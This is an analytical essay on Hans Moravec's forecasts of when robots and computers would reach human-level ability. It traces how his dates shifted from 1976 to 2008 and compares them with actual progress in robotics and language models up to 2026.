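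That gives 2038, close to the 2040 in the original timeline, although Moravec allowed up to 50 years for human-level robots in the same article. The figure of 20 years is questionable, because three years earlier he had compared the first computer-controlled robots, built around 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems, and his own robots of 2000 to guppies. By that comparison, robots took 30 years to get from the first nervous systems to guppies. At that rate, they would need about 52 years to cover the remaining 350 million years of evolution, and would reach human level around 2055.

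### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

Both calculations assume that whatever took evolution a long time will take engineers proportionally long. In their defence, Moravec argued that evolution produced new designs at a roughly steady rate even while brains grew exponentially. Steady engineering effort should therefore also produce exponential growth, especially as computers take over more of the design work. Engineers would need no great theoretical insight, because every animal along the way was a working design.

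But human intelligence was not a goal of evolution, and a long gap may only mean that bigger brains brought too little advantage. Moravec's own history has such a gap after small mammals appeared about 220 million years ago. By his account, the largest brains then changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. Those 155 million years count as more than 15 years of robotics at his conversion rate, but there is no reason to think engineers will need 15 extra years at that point.

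Moravec's ratio of ten million years of evolution to one year of robotics also fails outside the period he took it from. He compared a light-seeking robot "tortoise" of 1950 to bacteria and the robots of 1970 to the first animals with nervous systems. Life took roughly three billion years to get from one to the other, so by his ratio roboticists should have needed 300 years instead of 20. For abstract reasoning, the ratio gives too short a time. In 1991 he guessed that abstract reasoning was less than 100,000 years old, which converts to under four days of work, yet he allowed a decade for the step to human reasoning. The parallel is more useful as a hint about which abilities are hard to copy. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so it is plausible that those skills involve more than people notice.

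Reviewers of *Robot* raised practical objections. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, had "the gravest doubts" about the timeline and thought software a bigger obstacle than hardware. He pointed to the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program which facts matter to a situation. Even a trivial inference can draw on background knowledge from anywhere in human culture, and programmers cannot write it all down. This was a strong objection to the simulator, which Moravec expected thousands of programmers to fill with such knowledge.

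Holt also asked who would profit from a robot that could do everything a person can, since people already exist and can have children without any special skill. Moravec's product plan is a partial answer, because nobody has to finance a human-level robot in advance if sales of robot vacuum cleaners fund the next, slightly better machine. But this works only if the cheap early robots sell and lead to more capable ones.

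### Robots in 2010, 2020 and 2026

*Robot* suggested that home cleaning machines might appear around 2005, and the American company iRobot launched its Roomba in 2002. The Roomba was much simpler than Moravec had thought necessary. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, Moravec (1998) described a "Dustbot" with twelve small cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer that would memorise a home in three dimensions. The early Roomba had no map and covered the floor by spiralling, following walls and bouncing off furniture. It cost about $200 and sold in the millions. In *Robots*, a talk from October 2000, Moravec forecast a vacuum cleaner for 2010 that would plan its own routes and empty itself, and iRobot was selling one by 2018.

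The larger robots with arms did not follow. In 2010, when lizard-level robots were due, one of the most capable household machines was the PR2, a two-armed research robot. *Cloth Grasp Point Detection Based on Multiple-View Geometric Cues* (Maitin-Shepard et al., 2010) reports that the PR2 folded all 50 towels it was given, none of which it had seen before, but took nearly 25 minutes on each. Moravec had expected products that could do almost any chore.

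By 2020 the learning methods Moravec forecast for his later generations of robots were working in laboratories. OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of the cube, while a conventional program chose the moves. Training in simulation is recognisably Moravec's mental rehearsal, an ability he had dated to 2030. He expected robots to learn "very quickly" this way, but the hand needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice and solved only a fifth of the hardest scrambles.

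Robots have improved a great deal since then. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That was a proof of concept, and one failure in 25 is far from six months without a mistake. Homes are less orderly than factories. In October 2025, when the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, it planned to have remote staff guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

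A lack of computing power cannot explain the delay. According to the graphics-card prices that Ponce plotted, $1,000 bought five times the computing power of a mouse-level robot in 2008 and ten times that of a monkey-level robot by 2022. These are peak speeds, but the margin is so large that robots still had far more than 5,000 MIPS available, and they could not do most simple chores. This counts against Moravec's premise that robots' abilities grow with computing power, at least on his schedule.

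### Reasoning came first

Moravec was right that physical skill is harder than it looks. IT World Canada quoted him as saying that it is "much, much harder for a computer to vacuum the rug than to prove theorems". Computers had some success with theorems even then. Case mentioned a program at Argonne National Laboratory that had recently settled an algebra conjecture after more than 50 years. Computers have since become much better at proofs, while no robot can yet be trusted to tidy an ordinary house unaided. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This major conjecture about the limits of efficient computation had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month.

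Superhuman theorem provers are consistent with Moravec's forecasts, because he expected separate reasoning programs to reach that level. He did not foresee that a program without a body would acquire general common sense. In his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he proposed the bottom-up evolution of robots as the way "to create the necessary foundation" for full intelligence. Language models acquired much of that foundation from text. They can state that antibiotics do not mend bicycles and suggest that a cook with a bruised elbow should move along the counter. They also made Holt's frame problem a much smaller obstacle, because nobody had to write the background knowledge down as rules.

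Moravec's timeline still has the order wrong, because in it robots had to rebuild for themselves the foundation that evolution had built before machines could reason broadly. A defender of Moravec can point out that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models may well have acquired that foundation from it.

The order in which machines gain abilities also affects employment. Moravec pictured employment as a triangle, with robots entering at the broad base of low-paid jobs and pushing people upwards. Case objected in 2000 that automation was already removing jobs from the middle, including those of managers and skilled production workers, leaving work that was too complex for machines and work that was not worth building a machine to do. Programs can write reports and software before robots can clean bathrooms, which fits Case's description better than Moravec's.

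Developers are now trying to add physical skill to systems that can already reason, the reverse of Moravec's plan. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Having a body may also improve a model's reasoning. An overview by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, *robotics and embodied intelligence*, suggests that putting AI into robots could help models learn richer representations of the world.

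## How Moravec changed his dates

Moravec's first forecasts were his most optimistic. In 1976 he thought a million-dollar computer could match the brain within ten years. By 2003 he allowed up to fifty years for a human-level robot. In the table, the hardware column gives the year by which he expected human-equivalent computers, and the arrival column the year by which he expected working machines. The last column gives the number of years to the hardware and, after the slash, to a human-level machine.

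| Forecast made | What he forecast | Conditions | Hardware date | Arrival date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, revised 1978 | Million-dollar computer; thinking machines | Computing gets 1,000 times cheaper; software keeps pace | 1986–88 | 1986–88 | 10 / 10 |
| 1978 | $10 million computer; "truly smart machines" | Computing gets 10,000 times cheaper in 20 years | About 2000 | 2010 | About 20 / 32 |
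| 1988 | $10 million and $1,000 computers; human-level robots | Price trend continues | Before 2010; 2030 | 2038 | 22 and 42 / 50 |
| 1991 | Human-equivalent computers; four robot generations | Power grows a thousandfold every 20 years | Before 2041 | First 2000–2010; human level 2030–2040 | Under 50 / 39–49 |
| 1995 | Robots better than people at every job | – | – | About 2040 | – / 45 |
| 1998 | Cheap human-equivalent computers | Present rate continues | 2020s | – | 22–31 / – |
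| 1999 | Four robot generations | Early robots pay for later ones | – | First 2010; human level 2040 | – / 41 |
| October 2000 | Four robot generations | Early robots pay for later ones | – | First 2020; human level by mid-century | – / 50 |
| December 2000 | Computers; first universal robots | No cataclysm; early robots sell | 2020–2030 | First 2010 | 20–30 / – |
| July 2003 | Computers; four robot generations | Progress continues and creates a large industry | 2033 | First 2020; human level before 2050 | 30 / under 47 |
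| October 2003 | Computers; four robot generations | Present pace continues; early robots sell | 2023–2033 | First 2020; human level by 2053 | 20–30 / 50 |
| 2008 (updated 1999 article) | Computers; four robot generations | Present pace continues; early robots sell | 2028–2038 | First 2010; human level 2040 | 20–30 / 32 |

### Ten years and a million dollars

The earliest surviving version of the argument is *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), an essay Moravec wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford. He compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, which ran at roughly 1 MIPS. By his estimate, human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second on images of a million points each. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He also multiplied 40 billion neurons by 1,000 possible changes of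 state a second and again found that the computer was too slow by a factor of about a million. A million PDP-10s would run at about a trillion instructions per second, a hundredth of his 1998 estimate for the brain.

He then worked out what that much power would cost. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small processor and memory somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected cheap microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. Together these would make computing 1,000 times cheaper and bring the cost of human equivalence down to $1 million by 1986.

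This was a date for hardware, but he soon added one for the arrival of machines that could think as well as people. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that if software kept pace, such machines would "begin to appear in 10 years", and that another 15 years would bring their price down to that of a pocket calculator. He thought software should keep pace because large computers are a great help in writing programs. Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, repeated that the gap could close in ten years, and the 1978 revision of the 1976 essay gave the same figure. The date had therefore moved from 1986 to 1988 within two years.

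Moravec had written that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. His supervisor, John McCarthy, called this "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model in nine hours. McCarthy argued that if speed were the only obstacle, somebody could already demonstrate human-level vision, though very slowly. Moravec had a partial answer from his own experience. His robot's vision program took several minutes per image, and he needed tens of images to tell whether a change had helped, so he could try few ideas. Faster computers would help him find the right program, but this still meant that nobody had the program yet, as McCarthy had argued.

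Moravec's price forecast was too low by a factor of ten thousand or more. It implied that the power of a PDP-10 would cost about $1 in 1986, but by his own later account, workstations with that power cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. The forecast covered only a processor and memory, while a workstation is a complete computer, but that difference explains little of the error.

Moravec had become more cautious about price by the time he wrote a second essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He calculated that 10,000 of the best scientific computers, at $10 million each, would together match a brain. They would cost $100 billion, "an offer easily refused", but a 10,000-fold fall in price over the next twenty years would reduce that to $10 million by about the end of the century. He added that specialised circuits might reduce the cost to a year's salary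 in the same period.

In the essay, Moravec also forecast roughly human-level machines for 2010, which he did not do in *Mind Children*. He divided the evolution of intelligence into steps of 300 million years, from the first neuron to worms, from worms to "dumb vertebrates", and from those to humans. He matched these stages to electronic switching in 1920, computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" in 1980, and expected another thirty years to bring "truly smart machines by 2010".

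Three hundred million years of evolution in thirty years of engineering is ten million years per year, the same ratio that Moravec used in 2003 to reach 2038. But he had changed his view of how far machines had come. In 1978 he expected them to match simple vertebrates by 1980. In his October 2000 slides, he compared his own 1980 robot, which took five hours to cover 30 metres, to a slug, and only the robots of 2000 to a guppy.

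### Moravec's own explanation

In April 2004 Moravec wrote a short account of how his expectations had changed. He recalled first writing up the argument in 1974, when he thought that "an Apollo scale effort" could connect a million microprocessors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he no longer expected such a project, but he thought that spending like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he turned to estimating when ordinary researchers could afford the hardware.

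The ten years he remembered match the essays of 1976 to 1978, but the $1 billion does not. Those essays put the cost at $1 million and do not depend on a national project. He may have accurately remembered an earlier draft, or he may have combined two calculations. A million small computers would have cost $1 billion at 1976 prices, and the $1 million figure assumed a ten-year wait for prices to fall. He may also have confused some dates, because he recalled that a calculator cost $5 by 1974, but his 1976 price chart puts the $5 calculator in 1976.

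Moravec's memory of a 20-year forecast fits the 1978 essay well. But in the essay he based the forecast on falling prices and did not mention the weapons laboratories. He may have had them in mind at the time, or they may have been part of the television programme he was recalling in 2004.

Moravec recalled the date in *Mind Children* as "about 2020 or 2030", which is close to the book's 2030, though he misremembered the price as $10,000. He also dated the $1,000 machine in *Robot* to about 2030, which fits his 1998 paper better than it fits the book's graph.

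Moravec said his hardware dates moved later because nobody was going to pay for a special machine and because he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Both reasons are valid, but they explain less than half of the change between 1976 and 1988, when the date moved 44 years, from 1986 for a million-dollar computer to 2030 for a $1,000 one. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, the cheaper machine adds 15 years and the larger brain estimate adds five. The other 24 years come from a correction to his forecast of what computing would cost, and he did not mention that correction in 2004.

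### The robot dates slip by ten years

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec expected the first generation of universal robots between 2000 and 2010, with a new generation each decade and human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He also wrote that hardware would match the brain in "less than fifty years", an estimate that can be reconstructed from his figures. An ordinary computer ran at about 1 MIPS, a ten-millionth of his brain estimate at the time, and he put progress at a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a ten-millionfold increase would take about 47 years, until 2038, the year he had given for human-level robots in *Mind Children*.

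Moravec kept to these dates for most of the decade. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he expected third-generation robots by 2030 and robots that could do every job at least as well as people by around 2040. In 1999 he gave 2010 (the end of his 1991 range) for the first generation and 2040 for human level.

Moravec first clearly delayed his dates in his slides of October 2000, where he put robots that could do most simple chores at 2020 and robots comparable to larger mammals at 2030. He wrote that no human task should be beyond automation by mid-century. He was not consistent even there, since the abstract has universal robots arriving "sometime after 2010". Another version of the slides adds a frog-level robot in 2015 that could do several chores. Yet in December, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the essay that the slides accompany, he still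 expected universal robots "perhaps by 2010". Much of the essay's wording also appears in his *Scientific American* article, so he may have carried over the old date with the old text.

In 2003 Moravec settled on 2020 for the first generation of robots, but his dates for later generations varied. In *Robotics* (Moravec, 2003), an article for *Encyclopædia Britannica* dated July, he expected the first generation around 2020, the second within another decade, the third by 2040 and the fourth "before mid century". In *Robots, After All*, published in October, he kept 2020 for the first generation but allowed about 30, 40 and 50 years for the others, which gives 2033, 2043 and 2053. A caption in the same article gives "before 2050" for robots with human-scale intelligence. This does not strictly conflict with 2053, because "within 50 years" allows for an earlier arrival, but 2053 is the latest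 date he ever gave for these robots.

The October article also asks for more computing power at every stage:

| Generation | MIPS in 1999 | MIPS in October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First (lizard) | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Second (mouse) | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Third (monkey) | 5 million | 10 million |
| Fourth (human) | 100 million | 300 million |

The last figure is three times the "almost 100-million MIPS" that Moravec still gave for the human brain in the same article, and he did not explain the difference. The new figures are evenly spaced, each about 30 times the one before, while the 1999 figures rise by factors of 20, 50 and 20. This suggests that he placed the robots at equal steps on a graph of computing power and did not measure anything new. The higher target cannot by itself explain the later date. Tripling the power takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over three years at the slow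 pace of his 1999 robot schedule, but he had delayed his date for human-level robots by up to thirteen years.

Most of the delay came from Moravec moving the first generation of robots back ten years, which pushed back the later generations too. The gap between the first generation and the fourth grew only from 30 years in his 1999 forecast to 33 in October 2003.

Moravec gave no reason for the change in either 2003 article. His April 2004 account covers computing power but not the robot generations, so any explanation has to be inferred. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the cause, because in 1991 he had expected robots' computers to become a thousand times more powerful within a decade, and by 2000 his own robots had the 1,000 MIPS this implied.

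A likelier cause is that his products were late. In October 2000 he expected to have a "navigation head" for industrial vehicles on sale within three years. Three years later he had only just founded a company, Seegrid, and its first product, a self-driving cart, was about a year away. Seegrid did not sell its first dozen robots until late 2007. His expected date for home vacuum cleaners using his methods also slipped, from around 2005 to sometime in the decade after 2003. Moravec was relying on each kind of robot to pay for the next, so a delay at the start would hold up all the later generations.

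The last dates published under Moravec's name seem to be those in *Scientific American*'s 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots*, which repeats his old forecast of lizard-level robots by 2010 and human-level robots by 2040. The text was not simply reprinted, since it has new figures for computers and describes Seegrid's sales. But it is weak evidence that he had gone back to his earlier view. Taken literally, the 2010 date meant that robots able to do almost any simple chore were two years away, when Seegrid had sold a dozen warehouse vehicles. Moravec had made a more modest forecast for 2008 in *Hans Moravec: Robots Rising*, an interview by the writer Roy Christopher. He expected the first specialised utility robots by then, and Seegrid's vehicles just about met that description.

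### Was human-level AI always forty years away?

In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that Moravec had said in 1988 that human-level robots were forty years away, and that ten years later they were still forty years away. The complaint resembled a common joke that fusion power is always thirty years in the future. Moravec replied, "Patience," and added that fusion itself now seemed only ten years off. That was not much of a defence, since by 2008 no fusion experiment had released more energy than went into its fuel.

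Moravec could have given a better answer by pointing out that the forty years in *Mind Children* referred to hardware, while the book's opening line gave fifty years for human-level robots. His arrival date for the robots moved only from 2038 to 2040 between 1988 and 1999. The predicted wait therefore fell by nine years over an eleven-year period, roughly as it should if he had seen no reason to change his forecast.

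The charge fits much better once 2003 is included. In October of that year Moravec thought human-level robots "possibly available within 50 years". He had given the same wait in 1988, so the limit had moved from 2038 to 2053. The July 2003 article fits the charge slightly less well, since "before mid century" was less than 47 years away. The wait was never as steady as the joke suggests, though. It was ten years in 1976, 32 in 1978, and between about 40 and 50 from 1988 to 2003.

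Moravec's forecast for the first generation of robots is a better test than his distant forecasts, because he could move a distant date for years before anyone could show it was wrong. In 1991 he expected the first generation by 2010 at the latest, but in 2003 he expected it in 2020. The date had slipped by at least ten years in twelve.

The date for affordable hardware looks steadier. Moravec put it at 2030 in 1988, the 2020s in 1998 and about 2030 again in 2004. But in 2000, 2003 and 2008 he also wrote, in much the same words, that closing the gap between a personal computer and the brain would take 20 or 30 more years at the present pace. Over those years, by his own figures, the gap shrank from a millionfold to a hundred thousandfold and then to ten thousandfold. A hundredfold gain should have taken years off the wait. Slower progress could have justified keeping the same estimate, but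 in all three articles he cited the yearly doubling of the 1990s. The three date ranges still overlap, between 2028 and 2030.

The power he thought a lizard-level robot would need also kept rising, from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 5,000 in 1999, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in 2008. A 2008 desktop computer, at just over 10,000 MIPS, met every target except the newest. Moravec also raised his estimate for a guppy's brain from 1,000 MIPS in 2003 to 10,000 in 2008, so a typical personal computer matched a guppy in both years, even though it was ten times as powerful in 2008. Raising the targets may have been reasonable, since robots with 1,000 MIPS turned out far less capable than he expected in 1991. But it made his claim that ability follows computing power harder to test, because a robot's failure to match an animal could be taken as a sign that matching it required more MIPS.
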